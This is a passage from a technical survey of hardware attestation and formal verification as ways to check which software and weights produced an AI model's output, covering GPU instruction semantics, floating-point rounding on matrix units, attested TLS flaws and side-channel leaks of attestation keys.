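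The axioms include a model of Arm processors in which cores may see each other's writes out of order. They also include the hardware's check, on every memory access, that the current software may use that page. The C compiler must follow Arm's calling convention. The proof uncovered several bugs, one of them serious. When the firmware returned to the hypervisor, it did not clear some registers that could hold private data. The proof does not cover side channels or physical attacks.

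| System | Processor | Code | Extent of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRASED | 16-bit microcontroller | 4.5 kilobytes, and a monitoring circuit | 10 circuit properties, checked in 0.3 seconds |
| APEX | 16-bit microcontroller | VRASED's code, and a larger circuit | 20 circuit properties, checked in 3 minutes |
| ACE | 64-bit RISC-V, four cores | 8,000 lines of Rust | memory safety of a core part |
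| Arm CCA | Armv9-A, in simulation | 4,300 lines of C and assembly | 3,700 of those lines, with 20,600 lines of proof |

The CCA proof needed fewer than six lines of proof per line of verified code, compared with 21 for seL4 in 2013. But it leaves out two parts that matter especially for attestation: about 600 lines of start-up assembly and the cryptographic library that the monitor uses to produce reports. The theorem therefore does not establish that the report is correct, but it is strong evidence for the execution link because it shows that other software cannot alter the measured program during the run.

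Start-up code can undermine the report. *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* modelled attestation in Arm CCA and in Intel's comparable system, TDX, including the steps a machine takes to initialize itself. When the model included those steps, the integrity, freshness and secrecy properties failed for the trusted computing base that Intel claims.

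Firmware also changes after a proof. Ozga and colleagues note that the 2022 proof is hard to update as the code evolves. Slides by Arm (2024) describe rechecking the monitor with a different model checker, which reported 23 new violations. Some of these may be faults in the test set-up rather than the firmware. A verifier should check which version a proof covers and whether the attestation report shows that the machine runs that version.

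### What changes after launch

A fresh nonce proves that the signature is new, but the signed measurement may be months old. In CCA, the launch measurement is fixed when the virtual machine is activated, so it excludes anything the machine loads afterwards. A runtime with the right hash may later download a plug-in or generate new code, or a bug may let somebody alter it in memory.

Designers can deal with this by preventing changes or by recording them. The measured software can prevent changes by making its own code unwritable and blocking any other code from running. Proving that it does so means proving a property of machine code, and an ISA semantics is the right tool for that. The operating system can record changes by extending a register each time it loads a file, as Linux's IMA mechanism does.

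*Control-flow attestation* also logs the path that a program took through its instructions, so it can reveal an attack that leaves the code unchanged but makes it run in the wrong order. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues estimated how much hardware three such designs would need on their microcontroller. The least demanding would roughly double the chip's logic, quadruple its registers, and need 150 kilobytes of memory, though the chip can address only 64. The verifier must also know every valid path, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

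### Measuring the weights

Weights are data, so a report covers them only if someone has arranged to measure them. One way is to include them in the virtual machine's initial contents, which the launch measurement covers automatically. The other is to have the runtime B hash the weights when it loads them and extend a register with the result. Hashing 140 gigabytes at two gigabytes a second takes 70 seconds, which is acceptable at start-up but far too slow to repeat for every answer.

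With the second method, the identity of W depends on what B does. If B hashes the file on disk and then reads it again to load it, the owner, who controls the disk, could supply different bytes the second time. B therefore has to copy the weights into protected memory, hash the copy, and use it. B could also hash W correctly and then round the weights to save memory. The register would still contain the right hash, but the output would come from a quantized model. Only evidence about B's behaviour, such as a review of its source, can rule this out. B usually then sends the copy to a GPU, so the verifier has to combine the GPU's own report with the processor's.

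A verifier should also ask about other data that affect the output. Developers often adjust a model with an adapter, a small additional file of weights. The output can also depend on the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, the table that converts text to numbers, and the settings for choosing words. If the company hashes only the main weights file, it can change any of these without changing R.

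### Tying an output to a report

A valid report shows that a machine loaded B and W, but the company could run that machine, collect its reports, and take y from somewhere else. To prevent this, B must bind the report to the output, which it does by putting a hash of x and y in the field D before it requests the signature. Intel's SGX has a field for this purpose, and Sokolov's experiment used the equivalent field of a TPM.

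Signing a separate report for each answer may be too slow for a busy service. B can instead create a new key pair when it starts, put a hash of the public key in D, and sign each answer with the private key. A user then needs only one report to check the public key, and can use that key to check the signature on every answer.

Both methods depend on B submitting only its own outputs. The hardware signs whatever D contains and cannot check whether it is true. If other software on the machine could request a report, it could put the hash of a forged output in D and get a valid signature. The measured software must therefore control what can request reports. APEX meets this need in hardware by setting EXEC to 0 if anything other than the measured code writes to the output region.

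The binding holds even if the model picks words at random and nobody could reproduce the output.

### Reports that come from another machine

Users normally communicate with an AI service over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS certificate shows whose server is at the other end. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation report that identifies the software the server runs. In 2026, researchers showed that many ways of combining TLS with attestation do not guarantee that the machine described in the report is the one that receives the user's data.

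In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found one reason an attacker can divert a user's connection to a different server. Two designs, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed standard called TLS-a, send the attestation report in place of the usual certificate, so the user learns that the server runs approved software but not whose server it is. In a later presentation, Sardar (2026) describes the core problem as evidence bound to a server nobody has authenticated.

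Sardar also examined designs that send the report during the *handshake*, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The IETF draft *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026) uses ProVerif, a tool that searches protocols for attacks, to model the candidate ways of binding a report to a connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none of the seven methods tested prevented a relay, in which the user verifies a genuine server but encrypts data to a malicious one. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity and affects products including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

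How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that some of these attacks become possible when an attacker has compromised credentials that a server reuses. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, compromising those credentials requires a physical attack on the machine. It also considers designs robust if they bind the report to data such as the server's certificate as well as to a nonce. That is more optimistic than the finding about the seven methods, and it depends on the paper's assumptions. A physical attack might be hard for a distant criminal, but a dishonest owner already has the machine, so a regulator can't rely on physical access being difficult.

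Several groups have proposed repairs. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, the abstract of a talk on the research, suggests that attestation inside the handshake may never provide a strong binding by itself, and proposes attesting after the handshake. *Session Attestation* presents TLSLatch, a system that binds the report to the current connection's state at the receiving end and checks the server's identity separately. *TEE Anchor* adds proof that the machine belongs to a particular organization, which protects a customer from outsiders but wouldn't help a verifier who suspects that organization.

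A regulator who wants to know only where y came from can partly avoid the problem. If B puts a hash of x and y in D, the report covers the answer, so the route the answer took no longer matters. The connection still matters to a customer, who also wants to keep x secret.

### The cryptographic assumptions

Attestation relies on two cryptographic assumptions. Nobody can find two files with the same hash, and nobody can sign without the private key.

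The hash function has to meet a stronger requirement when the prover is dishonest. If an auditor produces a file, an attacker has to find a different file with the same hash. A company that produces its own files could instead look for any two files with the same hash, give one to the auditor and run the other. Finding such a pair, called a *collision*, is much easier. Researchers have found collisions for the older function SHA-1 but none for SHA-256.

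The second assumption is more exposed to advances in computing. Most attestation keys today use elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. The computer's owner could then sign any measurement as if it came from any affected chip. Replacing the algorithm is hard because the key, and sometimes the signing code, is built into the hardware, and servers stay in use for years. Old reports would lose their value too, because a forger could backdate new ones. A verifier can protect against backdating by publishing a hash of each report in a dated public log when the report arrives.

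Standards bodies have chosen replacements believed to resist quantum computers. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on problems about mathematical lattices. ACE already supports ML-KEM for its encrypted attestation files and lets the owner choose another algorithm. ML-KEM protects the secrets in those files but can't sign a report, which would need ML-DSA or another signature scheme.

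NIST, the US standards agency, published ML-KEM and ML-DSA as standards in 2024 and encouraged organizations to start moving to them as soon as possible.

This advice favours attestation hardware whose signature algorithm the manufacturer can replace. A manufacturer can also have each report signed twice, once with elliptic curves and once with a post-quantum scheme, so that a forger would have to break both. Some post-quantum signatures depend only on the security of a hash function, which attestation already relies on.

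## GPUs and other AI accelerators

An attestation report from a protected virtual machine covers software that runs on the CPU. But almost all of a language model's arithmetic runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or another *accelerator*, a chip that does many multiplications at once. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word it produces. The CPU runs B, which tells the accelerator what to compute.

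### One matrix multiplication, from the CPU to the matrix unit

Suppose that one layer of a model multiplies a matrix of 64 rows and 8,192 columns, with one row for each of 64 words, by a square matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 weights. On a server with NVIDIA GPUs, this happens roughly as follows:

1. B calls a routine in a numerical library. The library picks a *kernel*, which in this context means a program for the GPU, to suit the size of the matrices and the type of GPU.
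2. The driver puts the kernel's machine code in the GPU's memory. It writes a command containing the addresses of the code and the matrices, and notifies the GPU by writing to a special address.
3. Firmware and control circuits on the GPU read the command and divide the work among the GPU's cores.
4. Each group of 128 threads computes a tile of 64 × 8 results, so 1,024 groups cover the whole product. The threads copy pieces of both matrices into fast memory next to a *matrix unit*, a circuit that multiplies small blocks of numbers. One instruction multiplies a 64 × 16 block by a 16 × 8 block and adds the products to a running total. After 512 such instructions the tile is complete, and the threads write it to the GPU's memory.

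Under the CPU's semantics, step 2 is a handful of writes to memory. The results come back from an outside device, so the CPU's semantics does not constrain their values. A theorem about B can establish that B issued the right commands, but not that the accelerator carried them out correctly. To establish that as well, the behaviour link needs proofs about the kernels under a semantics of the accelerator's instruction set, and the fidelity link needs an accelerator that obeys that semantics. The driver and the firmware join the trusted computing base unless somebody proves them correct too.

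Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) divides the work in a similar way. *Tools and Methodologies for System-Level Design* (2025) describes a design in which the host processor sends instructions such as "read weights" or "multiply matrices" to the TPU, and a 256 × 256 grid of multipliers carries out the multiplication.

### NVIDIA's two instruction sets

NVIDIA documents PTX, a virtual instruction set that no chip runs. NVIDIA's compiler ptxas translates PTX into SASS, the native machine code of a particular GPU generation. The translation discards much of the program's structure. According to *CuLifter* (2026), PTX records the type of each value, while SASS keeps integers and floating-point numbers in the same untyped registers.

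Most AI computation ultimately runs as SASS, which is largely undocumented (Wan, Tan and Tian, *NVLift*, 2026). Outsiders have reconstructed parts of it. Avalos and Rogers (*EoSS*) extracted instruction formats from data inside NVIDIA's tools and ran the instructions on real GPUs. They released validated instruction sets for seven architectures, each with between 443 and 1,239 executable classes of instruction. NVIDIA supplies a program that turns SASS bytes into readable text, but no public program that does the reverse for recent data-centre GPUs. Gai (*Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, 2026) learned the reverse mapping from 3,225 compiled files and, in tests, reproduced their machine code exactly.

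With such tools, a verifier can split a kernel's bytes into instructions and test what each one does, but it has no official definition to compare the results with. A SASS semantics would also have to describe control codes, which a CPU semantics does not. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) explains that the compiler sets these codes in each instruction to determine when later instructions may start. If a code is wrong, an instruction could read a register before the new value has arrived.

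Measuring either PTX or SASS therefore has a drawback. If the company ships kernels as PTX, they have a documented meaning, but the driver compiles them on the company's machine, and the hash doesn't cover the resulting native code. If the company ships SASS, the hash covers the bytes that the GPU runs, but nobody has published a semantics for proving anything about them.

### Proofs about PTX

The most detailed formal work on whole kernels is *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026), which defines 81 forms of PTX instruction in Lean. Its model runs each thread separately and lets every read from memory return any value, because a GPU runs thousands of threads that share memory and a single step function for the whole machine would not capture what can happen. It then discards the combined runs in which some read returned a value that NVIDIA's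 memory rules forbid. A kernel is correct if every remaining run that finishes leaves the right results in memory. The paper also proves that at least one of the remaining runs finishes, because otherwise the theorem could be true of a kernel that never finishes.

In one of their examples, two threads share a counter that starts at 0. Each thread adds 1 to the counter and receives its old value. A thread that receives 0 writes 1 to x, and a thread that receives 1 writes 2 to y. Before the memory rules are applied, each thread could receive any value. The rules for this kind of addition require one thread to receive 0 and the other to receive 1, but either thread can be the one that receives 0. In both cases, x ends up as 1, y as 2 and the counter as 2. Large kernels often divide work this way, and the proof holds even though nobody can predict which thread will do which job.

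Koska and colleagues also verified a matrix multiplication that uses the H100's matrix unit, a simple form of FlashAttention (a common method for the attention step in language models), and a small layer that chooses between two expert networks. The kernels total 454 instructions. AI models helped to write the proofs, which total 34,034 lines, or about 75 per instruction. Half of those lines are for the 98-instruction H100 kernel, which copies data while it does arithmetic.

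These kernels are simpler than those in a commercial library. Koska and colleagues wrote them by hand because compilers produce optimised code that is harder to reason about. They assume that ptxas and the chip implement PTX correctly and that the kernels never trigger undefined behaviour. The model does not include the newest matrix instructions of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation or account for other GPUs changing memory during the run.

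They suggest that a model of SASS could remove some of these assumptions, because it would take the compiler out of the trusted computing base. The hardware issues SASS instructions in order and without predicting branches, which makes a GPU core simpler than a server CPU in this respect. The obstacle to building such a model is the missing documentation.

Automatic tools can prove narrower results with less effort. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) presents Volta, which checks whether two PTX kernels compute the same function. A developer could use it to compare an optimised kernel with a simple one that a reviewer can read. According to Koska and colleagues, Volta works only if each thread's path through the code does not depend on the data.

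### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD publishes manuals for the native instruction sets of its data-centre GPUs, so a verifier can look up what a machine instruction is supposed to do. However, these instruction sets have no complete public formal semantics, and Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) report in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* that the implementation details of the matrix units are undocumented.

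Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium AI chips have proprietary instruction sets, although both companies offer open languages for writing kernels. In *TAIDL*, Jain, Frigo and colleagues (2025) argue that languages such as Sail are a poor fit for these chips, because a single instruction may rearrange and multiply whole matrices. Their specification language describes an instruction as a series of matrix operations, and they use the description to generate a fast simulator for testing software. They specified the first-generation TPU, the matrix instructions in recent Intel CPUs (AMX), and Gemmini, an open academic design. *TensorLift* (2026) extracts such specifications from a chip's RTL, so an outsider would need the RTL to use it. A specification extracted from a faulty circuit would also describe the fault as correct behaviour.

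Amazon has gone furthest towards an official formal semantics for an accelerator. The talk abstract *Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier for the Trainium AI Accelerator* describes about 200,000 lines of Lean, which include a semantics for the chip's compute engines and a simulator that uses it to run Trainium binaries. A program generates the specifications of hundreds of instructions from the hardware team's source. The long-term goal is a verified compiler like CompCert. The specification changes several times a week (de Moura 2026, *Lean*), so a verifier would have to establish which version describes the chip in the server, and Amazon would have to let the verifier see that version.

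| Accelerator | Public description | Formal semantics |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | PTX documented, SASS largely undocumented | parts of PTX; no published one for SASS |
| AMD data-centre GPUs | native instructions documented, matrix rounding undocumented | no complete public one |
| Google TPUs | open kernel language, proprietary instruction set | first generation only, for testing |
| Amazon Trainium | open kernel language, proprietary instruction set | in progress inside Amazon |
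| Intel AMX | documented in Intel's manual | matrix instructions, for testing |

### Arithmetic that depends on the chip

A semantics for an accelerator also has to define its arithmetic exactly, which is hard partly because the order of additions can change the result. A computer stores a floating-point number with a fixed number of digits and rounds when a result doesn't fit. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, the sum of 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the other 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

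Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, produced the same effect by adding 1, 2⁻⁵³ and 2⁻⁵³ in different orders on an A100 GPU's matrix unit in 64-bit mode. The unit returned 1 + 2⁻⁵² when 1 came last, and exactly 1 in the other orders.

Matrix units usually add several products at once when they work with the smaller number formats that AI models use. The unit lines the products up with the largest one, discards the bits that extend beyond its internal width, adds what is left, and shortens the total to fit the output format. Manufacturers choose the internal width, the number of products and the final rounding, and have changed them between generations.

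The effect is easiest to see in sums just above 1. Let u be 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the 32-bit format. The published models of four matrix units imply these results for 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit output:

| Products to add | V100 | A100 | H100 and B200 | AMD MI100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, u/2, u/2 | 1 | 1 + u | 1 + u | 1 + u |
| 1, u/4, u/4, u/4, u/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 + u | 1 + u |
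| 1, u/4, u/4, u/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + u |

In all three rows, 1 + u is the 32-bit number closest to the exact sum. The V100 discards everything smaller than u before it adds. The A100 keeps one more bit, and the H100 and B200 keep two. The H100 and B200 still return 1 in the last row because they round the total, 1 + ¾u, down instead of to the nearest 32-bit number. The MI100 keeps every bit and rounds to the nearest. AMD's next generation behaves differently again and does not support the smallest 16-bit numbers.

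On the V100, the result can depend on the factors as well as on the values of their products. Khattak and Mikaitis added 2.25 and two products of 2⁻²³. The unit returned the correct sum, 2.25 + 2⁻²², when they formed 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5, but it returned 2.25 when they formed it as 1 × 2.25. A semantics that multiplied first and then applied one rule to the products would get one of these cases wrong.

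The same documented PTX instruction can give different results on different GPUs. For 8-bit inputs, the L40S runs it as a native 8-bit matrix instruction, while the H100 converts the inputs to 16 bits and uses its 16-bit matrix unit. According to Khattak and Mikaitis's models, adding 1 and 2⁻²⁰ this way gives 1 on the L40S and 1 + 2⁻²⁰ on the H100.

The kernel determines the rest of the order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that products inside one matrix instruction have no order among themselves, while successive instructions each round their result in turn. If several threads then combine their totals, they may add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. A library that picks a different kernel can therefore change the last bits of a result, even with the same weights, input and GPU.

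Such small differences can matter to the behaviour link. If two candidates for the next word have almost equal scores, a change in the last bit can swap their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. Koska and colleagues model every floating-point number as an exact real number. Their theorems can catch a kernel that multiplies the wrong rows, but they would be equally true of all the chips in the table above, even though those chips give different answers. Koska and colleagues leave proving that the rounding is harmless to future work.

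The models of matrix units could supply the missing definitions. Khattak and Mikaitis began with inputs designed to reveal particular features, built a software model from the results, and compared it with the GPU on up to ten million random inputs. They corrected the model after each mismatch until none remained. This is strong evidence for ordinary inputs, but an instruction that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. A user found one mismatch that earlier testing had missed, which led Khattak and Mikaitis to a special rule for extremely small products on the A100. Khattak and colleagues used the same method on three generations of AMD GPUs, and their results contradicted an earlier finding that the MI100 keeps only three extra bits.

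These models are written in MATLAB, so somebody would have to translate them before a theorem prover could use them. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) already expresses matrix multiplication on three older NVIDIA generations as logical formulas for an SMT solver. Its tests showed that the matrix units follow none of the rounding modes in IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Like an ISA semantics, all these models depend on tests for their accuracy. The hardware's behaviour also has no official definition, so NVIDIA or AMD could change it in the next chip without breaking any published promise.

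### What a GPU's attestation report covers

Even without a semantics, attestation can help establish which kernels and weights reached the GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how this works in the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA fuses keys into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it checks the signature on its firmware before running it, and can then produce a signed report for a TEE on the CPU to check. NVIDIA also documents this mode for the newer B200.

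A GPU's attestation report covers its firmware and configuration, such as whether confidential mode is on. It doesn't cover kernels or weights, which are loaded after the GPU has started and may change many times a second. Two identical servers running different models therefore produce the same GPU measurements. The report also can't detect a defective matrix unit that multiplies incorrectly.

The host has to measure whatever the GPU does not. A combined check could go as follows:

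1. The CPU launches a protected virtual machine and measures its contents, including B, the driver and the library of kernels.
2. The driver opens an encrypted connection to the GPU and requests a report with a fresh nonce. Code in the virtual machine checks the signature and compares the firmware with reference values. If anything is wrong, it stops.
3. B measures the weights in protected memory, then sends them over the encrypted connection.
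4. The CPU signs a report on the virtual machine, with a hash of the GPU's report and of x and y in the field D.

The outside verifier checks both reports. The CPU's report identifies the software that chose the kernels and sent the weights, and the GPU's report identifies the firmware that was supposed to protect them on arrival. The check in step 2 has to establish that the key for the encrypted connection belongs to the GPU that signed the report. Otherwise, a dishonest owner could relay a report from a genuine GPU while the virtual machine sends its work to something else.

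The claim about kernels and weights depends on the CPU's signature, so an attacker who has stolen the CPU's attestation key can make false claims about a genuine GPU's work. It also depends on the behaviour of the driver and B, which nobody has proved. For example, the driver could replace a kernel after the library had chosen it. A verifier could detect this from the hash only if they had examined the driver.

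Large models complicate the check. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least two GPUs have to share the weights and exchange partial results throughout the run. The verifier then needs a report from every GPU, evidence that all the reports belong to the same run, and protection for the links between the chips. If a switch connects the GPUs, the verifier has to trust its firmware or require encryption for the data passing through it. Otherwise somebody with access to the server could alter numbers as they travel between properly attested GPUs.

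Ansari reports that GPU confidential computing did not yet support workloads that span several GPUs, and that NVIDIA had indicated it would add this in a later generation. Ansari relies on an earlier report about hardware guarantees, so the limitation may not apply to the newest systems. Support on one GPU does not imply protection across eight, so a verifier should ask for evidence about the exact configuration in use.

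### Which services offer attested inference

Customers who buy answers from a large AI provider generally can't obtain this evidence yet. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined documentation from May 2026 for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, and found that none of the four offered attested inference through its programming interface.

| Service | What the documentation showed in May 2026 |
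|---|---|
| Anthropic | no confidential inference |
| OpenAI | no confidential inference |
| Google Vertex AI | Google Cloud sells confidential virtual machines and an attestation service, but model calls do not expose them |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS offers isolated enclaves on the CPU, but model calls do not expose them |

None of the four issued a certificate that tied an individual output to its input, the weights and the machine's configuration. Anthropic and Google signed some of a model's intermediate reasoning so that their systems could recognise it when a customer sent it back. Such a signature shows that the text came from the provider's service. It doesn't identify the weights or software that produced the text, and an outsider can't use it to check the provider.

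The survey left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and some specialised providers. Two consumer products, Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing, go further than these interfaces by using attestation to protect users' requests. A company can also rent confidential machines from a cloud provider and run a model on them itself. It then chooses what to measure and can show the attestation reports to a regulator.

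Ansari expects that providers could add attested inference within two or three years if regulators required it, because the hardware already exists and the main obstacle is a product decision. Certificates for individual outputs would take longer, since they exist only in research. The forecast for attested inference depends heavily on who is checking whom, as Ansari found none of the survey's twenty mechanisms, including attestation, adequate against a technically sophisticated state that runs the AI service itself.

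## Microarchitecture and side channels

Attestation on CPUs and GPUs depends on a signing key that should stay secret within the chip. A chip can execute every instruction correctly and still reveal this key. The ISA semantics defines what a program computes, but not how long it takes or what it leaves in the caches. An attacker who can measure these effects has a *side channel*, a source of information that the designers did not intend.

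### Why a correct chip can leak

The processor proofs described earlier compare the circuit with the semantics mostly when an instruction retires, and *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) defines compliance similarly. The number of clock ticks between comparisons does not affect compliance, so on a compliant chip it may depend on secret data.

To rule this out, we need *noninterference*, which means that two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to an observer. Let O(p, k) be everything an observer sees of a run with public data p, which includes the program, and secret data k. Noninterference holds if

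O(p, k₁) = O(p, k₂) for all p, k₁ and k₂.

Whether it holds depends on what the observer can see. One of Reineke's examples has two lines:

```
input * secret
return 42
```

Under the ISA semantics, an observer who sees only the returned value gets 42 whatever the secret is, so noninterference holds. But some chips multiply faster if one of the numbers is zero. Suppose a chip takes 1 tick to multiply by zero, 5 ticks for any other multiplication, and 1 tick to return. With an input of 3, the observer sees:

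| | Secret is 0 | Secret is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Returned value | 42 | 42 |
| Ticks | 2 | 6 |

An observer with a clock can distinguish the two runs, so noninterference fails on this chip. It would hold on a chip whose multiplier always takes 5 ticks, even though both chips conform exactly to the semantics.

Caches leak in a similar way, because a processor reads data faster if it has recently used the same block of memory. Reineke explains that with 32-byte blocks, an observer who times such accesses may learn all but the lowest five bits of a secret address.

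*Speculative execution* can even leak data that the program never uses according to the ISA. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside an array before reading it. The processor may guess that the check will succeed and read from that position before the check finishes. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, as the ISA requires, but the cache has already changed in a way that depends on the data it read. In 2018 researchers disclosed two such weaknesses, Spectre and Meltdown. Lau (2026) recounts in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* that nearly every high-performance processor since the mid-1990s was vulnerable. Lau calls this a conceptual design flaw rather than simply a bug, since the ISA includes no guarantees about caches.

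### From a leaked key to a false report

A leak is a failure of confidentiality, but the verifier needs to know whether B and W produced y, which is a question of integrity. A leak can undermine integrity too, because the verifier's evidence is a signature, Sign(k, R || nonce || D), where k is now the chip's private key. Anyone who learns k can compute this signature on any computer, for any R and D.

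Suppose the company secretly serves a quantized copy of W, and a regulator sends a nonce. The company sets R to the value that the approved software would give, puts a hash of x and the quantized model's answer in D, and signs with the leaked key. All of the regulator's checks succeed, although no machine loaded W. Unless the regulator knows which chip should reply, the key doesn't have to come from the server that produced the answer. The company can buy any genuine chip of the right kind and use its key.

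Most other secrets on a server are much less useful to a forger:

| Secret that leaks | What somebody could do with it | Effect on the claim about what ran |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | copy the model | none |
| A user's request | read private data | none |
| An auditor's test questions | train a model to pass the test | none, but the test result loses its value |
| A key with which B signs its answers | sign answers that B did not produce | answers signed with this key prove nothing |
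| The chip's attestation key | sign a report about any software | reports signed with this key prove nothing |

The first two rows matter a great deal to developers and users. But a company that runs its own model already has the weights, so it gains nothing by extracting them. To deceive a regulator about which software ran, it would want one of the keys in the last two rows.

Keys are also much smaller than weights, so even a slow leak can expose a key. *Citadel* (Drean, Gomez-Garcia et al., 2023) cites a timing attack across a network that extracts 15 bits per hour, and cache channels within one machine that carry more than a megabyte per second. At 15 bits per hour, extracting a 256-bit key would take about 17 hours, while extracting 140 gigabytes of weights would take more than eight million years. Even at a megabyte per second, the weights would take about 39 hours. These figures are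 only a rough guide, because an attacker also needs the machine to process the secret in a way that leaks.

A verifier can reject a key it knows has leaked, but a company that extracts a key from its own chip has no reason to announce it. A software update can fix the leak, but a stolen key still works unless the chip also gets a new one.

### The record on Intel and AMD processors

Intel designed SGX to protect enclaves from a malicious operating system but excluded microarchitectural side channels from its threat model. Lau describes a series of attacks, including Foreshadow in 2018, that extracted the core cryptographic keys from SGX enclaves. Each attack prompted new mitigations. According to Lau, SGX's successors (AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA) have some defences against timing attacks but still leave timing channels open.

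A recent example is *SKYFALL*, published in November 2026 by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google. The attack let software that controlled the hypervisor on AMD processors recover data from protected virtual machines, decrypted microcode (the processor's internal instructions), and protected system-management memory. AMD lists a microcode fix dated August 2026 and planned to give server makers firmware in November, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

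Skyfall's list of secrets does not include the attestation key. On AMD's servers, a separate security co-processor signs the reports, whereas the stolen SGX keys were in enclaves, which run on the same cores as other software. Moving the signing key off the main cores removes one way to steal it but doesn't protect the keys that B uses.

The Hacker News reports that the Skyfall team also recovered a disk-encryption key from a virtual machine they had modified for the test. If B signs its answers with its own key, as a busy service might, that key passes through the same kind of registers. An owner with this access might be able to steal the key and sign answers that B never gave, even though the original attestation report was genuine. Having the hardware sign a report for every answer avoids this particular risk.

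Researchers continue to find new leaks. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) covers three more side channels that could expose data between processes in the same virtual machine. Google Cloud told customers to patch their operating systems and then stop and restart their machines. Separately, AMD classified a reported timing channel on its Zen processors as a variant of known techniques rather than a new vulnerability, and referred developers to its existing advice. A verifier therefore can't assume that a vendor will fix every timing difference.

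Microarchitectural flaws can let an attacker change a program's execution as well as leak its data. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues used software on the host to change the stack pointer of a protected virtual machine on AMD processors. The stack pointer locates a program's temporary data and return addresses, so a wrong value can change what the program does next. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists microcode fixes and the minimum microcode versions that a verifier should look for in an attestation report.

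StackWarp broke the execution link without a stolen key. The measurement could be correct and the signature genuine even though the program no longer ran as written. Unlike a timing leak, this flaw makes the processor violate the ISA, so a complete proof of the processor design would in principle have ruled it out. Forging reports may not require a stolen key either, since a start-up attack such as XCA's *Mior* (2026) can make the hardware sign false ones.

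### Adding leaks to the semantics

A *leakage contract* extends the ISA semantics with a list of what each instruction may reveal. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) describes this as adding observations to the steps between machine states. Programmers can then reason about leaks without knowing how the chip works inside, and chip designers know which leaks they must prevent.

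Reineke illustrates this with a small processor that takes 32 ticks to divide, or 1 tick if the divisor is 0 or 1. A suitable contract for it is "every division reveals its divisor". If a program loads 6 and 7 into separate registers and then divides 6 by 7, its *contract trace* is nothing for each load and 7 for the division. The program is safe under this contract if only the 6 is secret, but not if the 7 is.

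Let T(p, k) be the contract trace of a run. The argument that a program is safe on a chip then has two parts:

1. **The program.** T(p, k₁) = T(p, k₂) for all secrets k₁ and k₂.
2. **The chip.** If T(p, k₁) = T(p, k₂), then O(p, k₁) = O(p, k₂).

Together, the two parts give noninterference on the chip for that program. The extended ISA semantics alone is enough to prove the first part. A contract that satisfies the second part for every program is called *sound* for that chip.

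A leakage contract turns promises about timing into statements that one can prove or refute. For example, the official Sail model cannot express the RISC-V timing guarantee Zkt. In a leakage contract, Zkt would mean that the instructions it covers reveal none of their operands.

A sound contract can still be too strict. Reineke's contract forbids a program from dividing by a secret number, even when that number is always at least 2 and every division therefore takes 32 ticks. A contract that revealed only whether the divisor is 0 or 1 would allow this program and still be sound.

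Finding a contract that is both sound and precise is hard. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) explains that writing one by hand takes a long time and a deep understanding of the processor, and that an unsound contract could lead to insecure code. It presents a method that generates contracts automatically from RTL. Outsiders can't apply the method to Intel's or AMD's server processors without access to the RTL for those processors.

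### Constant-time proofs

Cryptographers have long written code under an informal contract called the *constant-time* policy. It assumes that an attacker can observe which instructions a program runs, which memory addresses it uses, and the operands of any instruction whose duration varies, so the programmer has to keep secrets out of all three. This is practical for the short routine that signs an attestation report, but Drean and colleagues doubt that anyone will rewrite operating systems or Python libraries this way. A language model that sends each word to one of several expert networks also breaks the policy by design, because the addresses of the weights it reads depend on the user's text.

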